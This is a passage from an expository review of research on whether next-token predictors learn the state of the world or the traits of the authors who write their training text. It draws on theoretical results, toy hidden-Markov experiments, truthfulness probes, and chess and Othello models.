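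A predictor that knew whether each drug works would do better, with an average loss of 0.395. That is the unavoidable entropy in Dalla Riva's formula, and the remaining 0.25 is the excess from merging the two states. Reading a single verdict removes only about 0.09 of that 0.25, because one verdict is weak evidence of whether the drug works. After three authors all say that the drug works, the chance that it does is 0.96, so a model that has read many documents about one drug can come close to the minimum loss.

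Keeping track of authors helps in a different case, where the first author goes on to write about an unrelated drug. A promotional author will certainly say it works, and a careful one will say so half the time. The probability that this author is promotional is 0.46, so the best forecast that they will say the drug works is 0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73. A predictor that didn't keep track of authors would again stay at 0.65.

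The value of each kind of record depends on the mix of authors:

| Authors | Chance of "works" with no other information | Another author on the same drug, after one "works" | The same author on another drug, after one "works" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All careful | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 70% careful, 30% promotional | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| All promotional | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If every author is promotional, they write the same thing whether or not the drug works, so an ideal predictor can ignore whether it works. If every author is careful, what they write depends heavily on whether the drug works, but tracking the kind of author doesn't improve prediction because there is only one kind. When a corpus mixes the two, a model predicts better if it represents both whether the drug works and which kind of author is writing.

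### When authors copy each other

The example assumes that the careful authors judge the drug independently. Suppose instead that they all repeat the verdict of one newsletter, which is right 95% of the time. After one author says "works", the chance that the drug works is still 0.74, but the chance that another author agrees rises to 0.84. If a model had a record of the newsletter's verdict, adding information about whether the drug works would not improve its predictions. The best predictor would follow the newsletter's verdict even if it was wrong.

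So training rewards a model for tracking whatever the documents have in common. This is usually the fact itself if people checked it independently, but if they copied each other, it is the source they copied, which may be wrong. This seriously qualifies the world account, since much writing about medicine or history is based on other writing. Tracking the facts still helps the model predict the text in such cases if some authors have independent evidence, or if the truth shows up in related documents, such as reports from patients who took a drug.

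### Weak and rare distinctions

A real network has limited capacity and may not keep every distinction that could help it predict. Dalla Riva models this by adding a penalty, β, for each unit of information in the encoding. Splitting a group is then worthwhile only if it improves prediction by more than β × h, where h is the entropy of the split (0.69 nats for an even two-way split).

In the drug example, the gain from separating the two states is 0.25, so a model would keep the distinction under any penalty below about 0.36. If 90% of authors were promotional, the gain would fall to 0.026, and a penalty of 0.04 would be enough to remove the distinction. The gain is an average over all the contexts in training, so a fact that affects one context in a million adds very little to it, even if the fact matters a lot in that context. Other things being equal, we should therefore expect models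 to lose facts that are rarely mentioned or seldom affect what people write.

Dalla Riva doesn't claim that ordinary training minimizes this combined objective, and the theorem compares only one split at a time. When Dalla Riva calculated the best encodings for increasing penalties, the mergers followed the predicted order exactly for the *Commedia* and with one exception for the *Manifesto*.

### What cooperative speakers reveal about meaning

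Merrill and colleagues proved a result about whether someone could work out which sentences entail which others from the probabilities of texts alone. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every situation where x is true. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat".

The simplest proof assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when a speaker is as likely to say x and then y as to say x twice. Suppose a third of speakers believe that John has no cats, a third that he has one, and a third that he has two. Each says two sentences, chosen from "John has no cats", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats".

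Only speakers who believe there are two cats say "two cats", and they choose it half the time. The probability of "two cats" twice is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. The probability of "two cats" followed by "a cat" is the same, so the test correctly finds that "two cats" entails "a cat". In the other direction, the probability of "a cat" twice is 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, while the probability of "a cat" followed by "two cats" is only 1/12. These differ because speakers who believe there is one cat never say "two cats", so the test correctly finds that "a cat" does not entail "two cats".

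Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem therefore assumes speakers who follow principles from the philosopher Paul Grice, balancing how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. For these speakers, the condition for entailment becomes

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. Each side compares saying y with stopping, so the effort of saying y affects both sides equally. The sides match when y adds as little after x as it does after y itself.

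The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right and that speakers gain nothing by repeating themselves. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* that the original statement also contains an error. The equation can hold when y nearly contradicts x, so it doesn't prove entailment by itself.

Running the test by counting sentences in a real corpus would take far too much data. Merrill and colleagues estimated that it would need about 10¹⁰ sentences if each were four words long, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and 10¹⁷ if each were ten words long. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences it has never seen, but people rarely repeat a sentence immediately, so training does little to make its estimate of p(yy) accurate.

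The 2024 study tried the test on six families of language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The test detected entailment in ordinary sentences better than chance, but the models gave entailed sentences higher probabilities where the theory predicted lower ones. Models that predicted text better generally showed this reversed pattern more strongly. Some sentences, such as those built around "and" and "or", followed the original theory instead.

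The probable reason is that people repeat themselves. In six collections of text, Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences already followed from the five sentences before them. They reasoned that speakers who avoided redundancy would produce at most a few such sentences in every 100,000. Many of the examples repeated a point for emphasis. One restaurant reviewer, for instance, complained about a lemon in a beer and then added that it was a lemon and not an orange. Others were summaries or conclusions. The study tentatively suggests that people state conclusions because the preceding explanation has made them easy to follow. It also notes that errors in the models' probabilities could have caused the reversal.

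The models' probabilities contained information about meaning, but a researcher who used the original theory of speakers would have taken most of it to mean the opposite of what it did. Similarly, a favorable verdict on the drug means little until we know what sort of person wrote it.

Entailment is also only a relation between sentences. The proof uses what speakers believe, so it would give the same results if most of them were wrong about John. An ideal model would contain the information that anyone with two cats has a cat, but the theorem gives no reason to think it would contain the number of cats John has.

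### From ideal predictors to trained networks

These theorems describe predictors with the lowest possible loss, which training may not find. Dalla Riva says the loss formula doesn't show that realistic training converges to the best encoding. Another theorem guarantees a good encoding from finite data, but it assumes that the model makes perfect use of whatever it keeps. The amount of data required also depends on the number of ways to group the states, which is about 52 trillion for just 20 states. Dalla Riva calls this guarantee mainly conceptual.

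A trained model may also keep a distinction without using it well. Dalla Riva treats the resulting loss as a separate term and suggests that letting a model write out intermediate steps can reduce it. A wrong answer about a drug therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the correct information.

Dalla Riva's encoding describes the model's forecasts, not its activations. An enormous lookup table with the right probabilities would satisfy the theorem, although Li and colleagues would deny that it had a world model. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) argues that training a standard transformer only to predict the next token doesn't guarantee that its activations at one position will form a belief state, a summary of the past that contains everything useful for predicting the future. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens, so it doesn't have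 to collect that information at one position.

Even when a network has an adequate summary, prediction determines that summary only up to an invertible change of coordinates, according to *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026). One network could store the drug's effect and the author's honesty separately, while another could store two mixtures of them and predict equally well. A probe that combines many activations might find the drug's effect in both networks, but there is no general reason to expect a single unit for it like the sentiment neuron.

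## Experiments with small models whose data source is known

Nobody can write down the full process that produces web text, so nobody can calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would track. Some researchers avoid this problem by building the source themselves, as a small program with hidden states. They generate token sequences with the program and train a small transformer on them. They can then calculate what an ideal predictor would infer after each token and check whether the network's activations contain it.

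### Inferring a hidden state

Most of these sources are hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is always in one of a few states. At each step it emits a token and moves to its next state, with fixed probabilities, and an observer sees only the tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example called Zero-One-Random, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 with equal probability, and repeats. Its states for these three steps are S₀, S₁ and S_R, in that order.

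An observer who knows how the machine works, but starts reading at an unknown point, has to work out which state it is in. The best possible answer is a belief state, which gives each hidden state a probability based on the tokens so far. When a token x arrives, the belief state η becomes

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**).

Here η is a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that the machine, starting in one state, emits x and moves to another. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule applied one token at a time.

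At the start, each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 0. S₀ always emits 0 and leads to S₁, so it contributes 1/3 to S₁. S₁ never emits 0, so it contributes nothing. S_R emits 0 half the time and leads to S₀, so it contributes 1/6 to S₀. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives probabilities of 2/3 for S₁ and 1/3 for S₀. If the next token is 1, the machine must have been in S₁ and is now in S_R.

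| Tokens so far | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Chance that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Three of these belief states give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for later ones. The token after next is certain to be 0 after "0, 1", but has a 1/4 chance of being 0 after "1, 0". A network that merged these last two states would predict the next token just as well, but the one after it less accurately.

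### Fractals in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the tokens A, B and C. The tokens never fully reveal the state, so even an ideal observer can only assign a probability to each one. These belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final-layer activations to the belief states and found a two-dimensional subspace in which the activations formed nearly the same fractal.

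A flexible enough fit can find patterns that aren't there, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed into the center of the triangle.

However, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that Mess3's belief states and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent. A linear probe therefore can't show whether the network represents the belief states or only the next-token probabilities.

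A second source, Random-Random-XOR, emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the network's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the ideal belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. They matched the distances between next-token forecasts much less well, with an R² of 0.31. So the network kept information that is useful only for predicting tokens after the next one.

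The whole pattern for this source appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. They didn't test whether the network uses its belief states. They also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts this source perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require the linear form, although training produced it here. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) adds that attention, which combines information from different tokens, modifies the ideal updates. It uses the modified updates to explain the shapes in trained networks.

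### Beliefs about a world, an author or both

The mathematics does not specify what the hidden states represent. The three states of Zero-One-Random could be phases of the weather or moods of a writer, and the belief states would be the same. Shai and colleagues suggest treating the people in a training corpus as separate parts of one large source. A predictor would then have to infer both who is writing and what state that person is in.

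In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) argue that before calling something a belief state, we should ask what it is a state of. In their example, a controller can either reset a hidden bit to a coin flip or hold it fixed, and a noisy sensor reports the bit after each step. A model that has to predict the sensor after any series of actions needs infinitely many states, because the bit can be held for any length of time. But this controller never holds it for more than two steps, so a few states are enough to predict its actions and the sensor's readings together. A network trained on recordings of both may therefore have a compact model of the interaction without a full model of the hidden bit.

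Other experiments test whether a network tracks the parts of its source separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden processes so that each token encoded the output of all five. Tracking every combination of their states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained network used about 10. Even when the processes weren't truly separable, networks first learned to track them separately, which made their predictions worse, and added dimensions later.

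This matters for text because what a document tells us about the facts can depend on what we know about its author. In the earlier example of careful and promotional writers, reading "works" once raised both the chance that the drug works and the chance that the author is promotional. If we then learned that the author was promotional, the chance that the drug works would fall back to 0.50. Two separate estimates can't represent this dependence. The bias toward separate records suggests that a network might learn facts and authors separately at first and connect them only with more training, but nobody has shown this for real text.

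In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences produced by two agents that respond to each other. The networks represented beliefs about each agent in a separate subspace, and linear probes recovered both sets of beliefs almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, the forecasts moved about 98% of the way to the ideal forecasts for the new belief. This intervention provides the causal evidence that the 2024 study lacked, although the method didn't work for every source.

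When Ehrlich and colleagues removed one agent's tokens from the data, an ideal predictor could no longer keep the two beliefs separate. It needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the trained networks also used more dimensions. Written text resembles this harder case, since the world affects the text but produces none of its tokens. Ehrlich and colleagues also proved that any process with two streams of tokens can be described as two agents responding to each other. So finding two separable parts in a network doesn't prove that the source had those parts.

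A network's architecture also affects whether it forms a separate map of the world. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained networks on random walks across a grid that had to end at a given point after 20 steps. The transformers first computed a map of position and elapsed time, which was nearly the same whether the walks had one endpoint, two endpoints or obstacles. Later layers converted this map into a forecast for the particular kind of walk. Recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a running memory, predicted equally well without a separate map. Good prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a separate map of the world, even when one would be useful.

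### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

In Andreas's toy experiment, the hidden states are authors. He imagined an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten statements that its single author believes. Andreas trained a recurrent network on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote them.

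Of the articles the network wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the other 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from its average activations on A-type articles, it wrote A-type articles 89% of the time and O-type articles otherwise.

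The 98% is about as good as possible if each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and share no statements. An O-type author then has a 1/16 chance of drawing the first five statements all from one set, which makes the article look like an A-type or B-type author wrote it. O-type authors write a third of the articles, so even an ideal reader would be wrong about 2% of the time.

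The experiment supports the authors account, but it could not have supported the world account. Each author's beliefs completely determine what that author may write, so the truth of the statements has no effect on the text. Under Dalla Riva's theorem, a model loses nothing by ignoring facts that don't affect the text. The experiment shows that a network can infer who is writing when there is nothing else to infer.

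### Truthful and untruthful authors

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for why a model might distinguish truth from falsehood without receiving labels. They use "persona" to mean a group of authors whose writing shares features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. They hypothesize that a model infers from the context whether the author belongs to a truthful group and continues the text accordingly. It can do this only if truthful authors in the training data share such features.

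One experiment used made-up arithmetic. Each line of the data named an author and gave an equation with an unfamiliar operator. Every operator had two possible rules, and the researchers picked one at random to count as true. For example, applying an operator to 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true rule, addition, and 1 under the false rule, subtraction.

In one version of the data, two authors used the true rule at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each author was truthful about different operators, so there was no generally truthful group. The researchers trained a probe to predict, before the network answered, whether its answer would follow the true rule. On operators that the probe hadn't been trained on, it worked better and its results varied much less when the data contained a truthful group.

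The next experiment had seven authors and four operators, but the training data showed four of the authors using only three of the operators. The researchers asked the network what these four would write with the remaining operator. When the data included a truthful group, the network gave true answers for the author who had been truthful so far and false answers for the one who had been untruthful. When the data had no such group, the network gave mostly false answers even for the most truthful author, because the most similar author in the training data used the false rule for that operator.

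Finally, Joshi and colleagues looked for the answers themselves in the network's activations. Just before the network answered, probes recovered the true answer in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, depending on the author. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation succeeded in at most 48% of cases. The network seems to have computed both answers and then selected one based on the author.

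The researchers assigned the label "true" at random, so swapping the labels would not change the structure of the training data or the two groups the network learned. The network represented both rules and which group was writing, but the data distinguished the "true" rule from the other only by who used it. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that both answers were also equally easy to compute in this experiment, which may not be the case for real text.

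### Training on unrelated true answers

Joshi and colleagues also tested Alpaca, a larger model that had already had some post-training. They used TruthfulQA, the set of questions by Lin, Hilton and Evans that people often answer wrongly. They trained Alpaca on true or false answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it on ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

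| Further training | TruthfulQA, rated by a model | TruthfulQA, rated by people | Other misconceptions, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| True answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| False answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| TriviaQA | 24 | 15 | 45 |
| MS MARCO | 38 | 21 | 49 |

The test questions had no factual connection to the training questions. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for example, doesn't help a model answer questions about the climate. Training on a fifth of the questions worked about as well as training on four fifths, and truthfulness also improved on whole categories left out of training. The most natural explanation, which also fits the arithmetic results, is that the model could already produce many of the true answers and training changed which answers it selected.

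Part of the effect could have a simpler explanation. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often correct, and a model could learn to reject whatever the question assumes. On the separate set of misconceptions, the improvement from 54% to 59% was well within the margin of error, but the drop to 31% was not. The researchers did the human ratings themselves.

Joshi and colleagues also used a probe to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful from its activations on the question alone, but it worked only moderately well (an F1 score of about 65%). The answer didn't exist yet, so the probe must have detected something else, which they think was probably the style of the question or a false assumption in it.

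### True statements that occur together

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could learn to separate true from false statements without clues from style. They assumed only that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a document says that the moon landing was a hoax, its next claim is also more likely to be false.

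Each of their training examples contains two subjects with an attribute after each, such as "capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random. If a model has memorized the correct attributes, it can check the first one and use the result to predict the second. When there are many possible attributes, knowing whether an example is true reduces the loss on the second attribute by

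H₂(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

The saving is largest, at 0.69, when half the examples are true, and only 0.056 when 99% are. A small transformer trained on data that was 99% true learned to distinguish true from false examples, but slowly. It memorized the attributes within about 1,000 batches and at first predicted the correct attribute even after a false one. After about 7,500 batches, a direction separating the two kinds of example appeared quite suddenly. Around the same time, the network began to assign a lower probability to the correct attribute after a false one.

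Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the network does this. Attention averages the representations of the first subject and its attribute. The network learns representations that nearly cancel when the attribute is correct, so a true pair leaves a shorter vector than a false one. The network then rescales its activations to a standard size, which turns the difference in length into a linear separation and makes the next prediction more confident after a true pair.

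The same two stages appeared in small transformers trained on simple English sentences. In a large model, Llama 3 8B, the probability of the correct word was about 4.6 times as high after two true sentences as after two false ones.

Their evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary writing is weaker. In a collection of news articles with labeled events, two events from the same article were both labeled certainly false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report of a canceled meeting would contain an event labeled false, so the result is only weak evidence that errors and lies cluster.

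Joshi and colleagues' explanation relies on features that truthful authors share, whereas in Ravfogel and colleagues' data the only clue is whether an earlier claim matches a memorized association. To use that clue, the network needs something like a record of facts, because it has to compare the context with what it has memorized. The result of that comparison describes how reliable the document is, so in this experiment the truth direction represents a property of the process that generated the text, even though the network computes it from a record of the world.

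That record is also only as accurate as the training data. The "correct" attribute in these experiments is the one that appears most often with its subject. If most authors made the same mistake, the network would memorize it and treat accurate documents as unreliable.

### Independent and shared mistakes

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show how a model can learn facts that most of the writers of its training text get wrong. They simulated 100 experts writing about a fictional world. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and had a random error for each of the others. A model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. The experts' errors differed, so the correct answer was usually still the most common one.

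When the program instead sampled answers from the model's probabilities, accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The model still predicted the authors' errors, as it was trained to do, but its probabilities also contained a better answer than any one author could give. This works only when the errors are independent. Abreu and colleagues argue that if authors share misconceptions, the model can still outperform them if people write more about what they know well.

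Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared random errors with consistent ones. The training text contained two solutions to each of 5,000 mathematical problems, one correct and one incorrect. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would assign 50% probability to the correct solution and split the other 50% among all the errors the data generator could have made. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% to the correct solution, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size assigned slightly under 50% to the correct solution. Krestnikov attributes most of this shortfall to the false solutions being shorter.

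One other consistent rule did lose some probability, and Krestnikov has no explanation for the difference. Even so, these results limit the compression argument for the world account. A false rule that is as regular as the true one can be equally easy to compress, so compression alone does not lead a model to assign the true rule more probability.

### From toy sources to web text

Balcells and colleagues tested whether belief states also appear in large models that never trained on the source. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, most of them designed for the study. The language models had to work out the source from the prompt. After enough letters, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

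For two of the four families of sources, the activations contained more about the belief state than the ideal next-token probabilities could explain. The results were mixed for the third family. For the fourth, Mess3, the belief state can't be separated from those probabilities. When the researchers replaced the belief state in the activations over the last ten letters, the models' predictions shifted toward those for the new state.

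The high R² values are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear, because probes also did surprisingly well on activations from sequences with only short-range patterns, and some of what they recovered was common to whole families of sources. Balcells and colleagues also note that changing a belief state changes the next-token forecast it contains, which could explain the effect on the output. The study still shows that belief states aren't limited to small networks trained on a single source, but it doesn't establish that the same models keep such states for the authors and facts behind ordinary prose.

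Shai and colleagues' original sources had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. The belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the network has activations, so a model would have to compress it, and we can't learn from toy experiments which parts it would keep. Toy experiments also simplify the relation between authors and facts. Joshi and colleagues put the author's name before every equation, but a reader of web text usually has to infer who is writing, and real authors are often reliable on one subject and wrong on another.

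Nobody can calculate the ideal belief state for web text, so we can't compare a model's internal state with it. Board games are an intermediate case, because people choose the moves but the rules are fully known. Shai and colleagues suggest that in chess and Othello the belief state is the position on the board, because it determines the probabilities of all future moves. This is exactly true only if all players choose moves in the same way. When players differ in skill, an ideal predictor also has to infer how skilled the players are.

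## Chess and Othello models: the board and the player

The record of a chess game is a text, and the world it describes is the board. Anyone can check the position, because the moves so far determine it exactly. The players produce the text, and their ratings measure how well they play. A network trained only on the moves is given neither the positions nor the ratings, so researchers can test whether it has learned to infer either.

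### Othello models and random games

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The transcripts record only the square where each new disc lands, so the model has to infer any color changes.

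On new games, the model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorization, the researchers picked one of the four possible first moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained another model on the rest. That model predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, even on openings it had never seen.

A nonlinear probe identified the contents of 98.3% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reached 99.6% with a simpler linear probe, provided it classified discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was, instead of black or white. When they edited the activations to change the color of one disc, the average number of errors in the model's predictions of legal moves on the altered board fell from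 2.72 to 0.10. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and recovered the board layout from them with up to 99% accuracy.

Random games have almost no author to model, because a program chose the moves without strategy. In Andreas's encyclopedia, by contrast, the authors were the only thing to infer. Li and colleagues also trained a model on championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. But they had only about 140,000 such games, so the higher error rate could reflect either human strategy or a lack of data.

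### A chess model that tracks both

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models to predict the text of human chess games one character at a time. The training data was 16 million games from the website Lichess, written in ordinary notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger model, which had 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 games it played, none still matched a training game by the tenth turn.

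Linear probes on this model identified which of 13 possible contents a square had with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. Other probes used activations from turns 25 to 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. They were 90.5% accurate, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. This task was easier because it excluded the players in between, and most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900. In an earlier test, a probe that estimated the exact rating was off by an average of 150 points, compared with 215 on an untrained network.

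In one test of whether the model used this information, Karvonen picked a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted the direction for that piece on that square from the activations, leaving the game text unchanged. Without this edit, only 40.5% of the model's moves were legal on a board with the piece missing, and most of the illegal moves were attempts to move that piece. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. The edit also made the positions of some other pieces less distinct in the activations.

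For player skill, Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average from 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this "skill vector" to the activations should make the model play as if the players were stronger. In each condition, the models played 5,000 games against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level, rated about 1300. Some games began from the normal position and others after 20 random moves. The table gives the win rates in percent, counting a draw as half a win.

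| Model and starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 16 layers, after random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 8 layers, after random moves | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

### Playing as well as the inferred player

The random moves greatly reduced the models' win rates, even though such moves shouldn't favor either side on average. Karvonen suggests that the random moves lower the models' estimate of the players' skill, so the models predict weaker moves.

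An ideal predictor would do the same. Suppose weak players blunder on 10% of their moves and strong players on 2%. If a player who is equally likely to be weak or strong blunders three times in ten moves, the odds become about 69 to 1 that the player is weak. The best prediction is then a weak player's move, even if the network has the information to find a better one. Adding the skill vector would counteract this inference.

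Karvonen tested the idea by applying the skill probe to 4,000 games that began with random moves, and the probe classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. The explanation also fits the small improvement from the normal starting position. The average rating in the training data was 1690, above the model's own level, so the model's ability probably limited its play more than its estimate of the players' skill did. On this account, the model plays about as well as the author it infers, up to the limit of its own ability.

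There are other possible explanations. The probe was trained on ordinary games and could only classify games as high-skill or low-skill, so it may have labeled the random games low-skill because they looked strange. The skill vector contains every average difference between the two groups of games, which may include their openings or how many pieces remained. Adding it also recovered only about half of the larger model's lost win rate. The other half might be due to worse tracking of the board in unfamiliar positions, which imitating a stronger player wouldn't fix. The drop after subtracting the vector is weaker evidence because many changes can make a model play badly, although more than 98% of its moves stayed legal.

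Maia-2 is a chess model that takes a position and the players' ratings as input and predicts the move a person with the given rating would make. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied positions where Maia-2 predicted a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. They trained probes to detect 172 features of a position, such as threats to particular pieces. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating.

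The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into a move. This raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the improvement remained when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating. Separately, they strengthened internal features associated with the relevant threats, which raised the share to 42.7%. Strengthening random features raised it only to 16.3%.

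A threat that a weak player overlooks is the closest thing in chess to a fact that an author gets wrong. Maia-2 still represents the threat when it predicts the weak player's move, as we would expect if the world account were right. But this is less surprising than it would be in Karvonen's model, because Maia-2 is given the board and doesn't have to infer it.

The rating also affects more than the final choice of move. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, a related model with eight layers. Litman removed each attention head, one of the parts that combine information from different squares, and measured how much the score of a move changed. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer for moves that attack the king and queen at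 once, and by less for quiet moves and blunders. So the network may keep the same information about the board for every player but process it differently.

### Beating every player in the training data

A model trained only to imitate players can play better than all of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The result depended on temperature, a setting that controls how often a program picks a model's less probable moves. When the temperature was near zero, so that the program almost always picked the most probable move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

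Zhang and colleagues proved that, if every player is equally likely to face any given position, a low temperature is necessary for a model to outplay the players it learned from. In that case, an ideal predictor's forecast averages what the players would do, so moves sampled from it are only as good as the players' moves on average. Picking the most probable move works like a majority vote, as in the simulation by Abreu and colleagues. In the weakest model's games, lowering the temperature from 1 to near zero raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Most of the benefit came from large improvements in a few positions.

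Here too, the players have to make different mistakes from one another for the model to outplay them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in the moves of the group that included players rated up to 1500, and they think this is why the model trained on that group's games didn't outplay its players. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player with random errors added, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in this way.

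A low temperature may be unnecessary if players more often face the positions they handle well. This is the chess version of the condition Abreu and colleagues gave for writers who share misconceptions.

A model can beat the players by predicting what most of them would do, without representing which moves are good. In that respect the result fits the authors account. But after about the fifteenth move, most positions are new, so the model has no recorded moves to count. To predict what players would do in those positions, it needs some information about the board.

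### How reliable is the board?

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that legal predictions and accurate probes are not enough to show that a model has a coherent picture of the world. One of its tests uses two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. Both leave the same legal continuations, so a model that tracks the board should accept the same moves after each.

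They applied the test to the two Othello models from Li and colleagues. The model trained on random games passed for 98% of boards, while the model trained on championship games passed for almost none. In another test, they replaced 10% of each model's moves with random legal ones. The random-games model still completed 97% of games without an illegal move, but the championship model completed 5%.

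The first of these tests is not entirely fair to a model of human games. It counts a continuation as accepted only if the model gives each move at least a 1% probability, but two sequences can lead to the same board and suggest players of different strength. Even an ideal predictor might then give a poor but legal move more than 1% after weak play and less than 1% after strong play. A model could therefore fail this test because it tracks the player as well as the board. Tracking the player doesn't explain the illegal moves after random replacements, since no player can make an illegal move.

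More data helps but doesn't solve the problem. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models, some on Karvonen's Lichess games. They had each model play against a program that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The program got a standard model trained on the Lichess games to make an illegal move in just under 40% of games that began with familiar openings and in 86% of games that began with 60 random moves.

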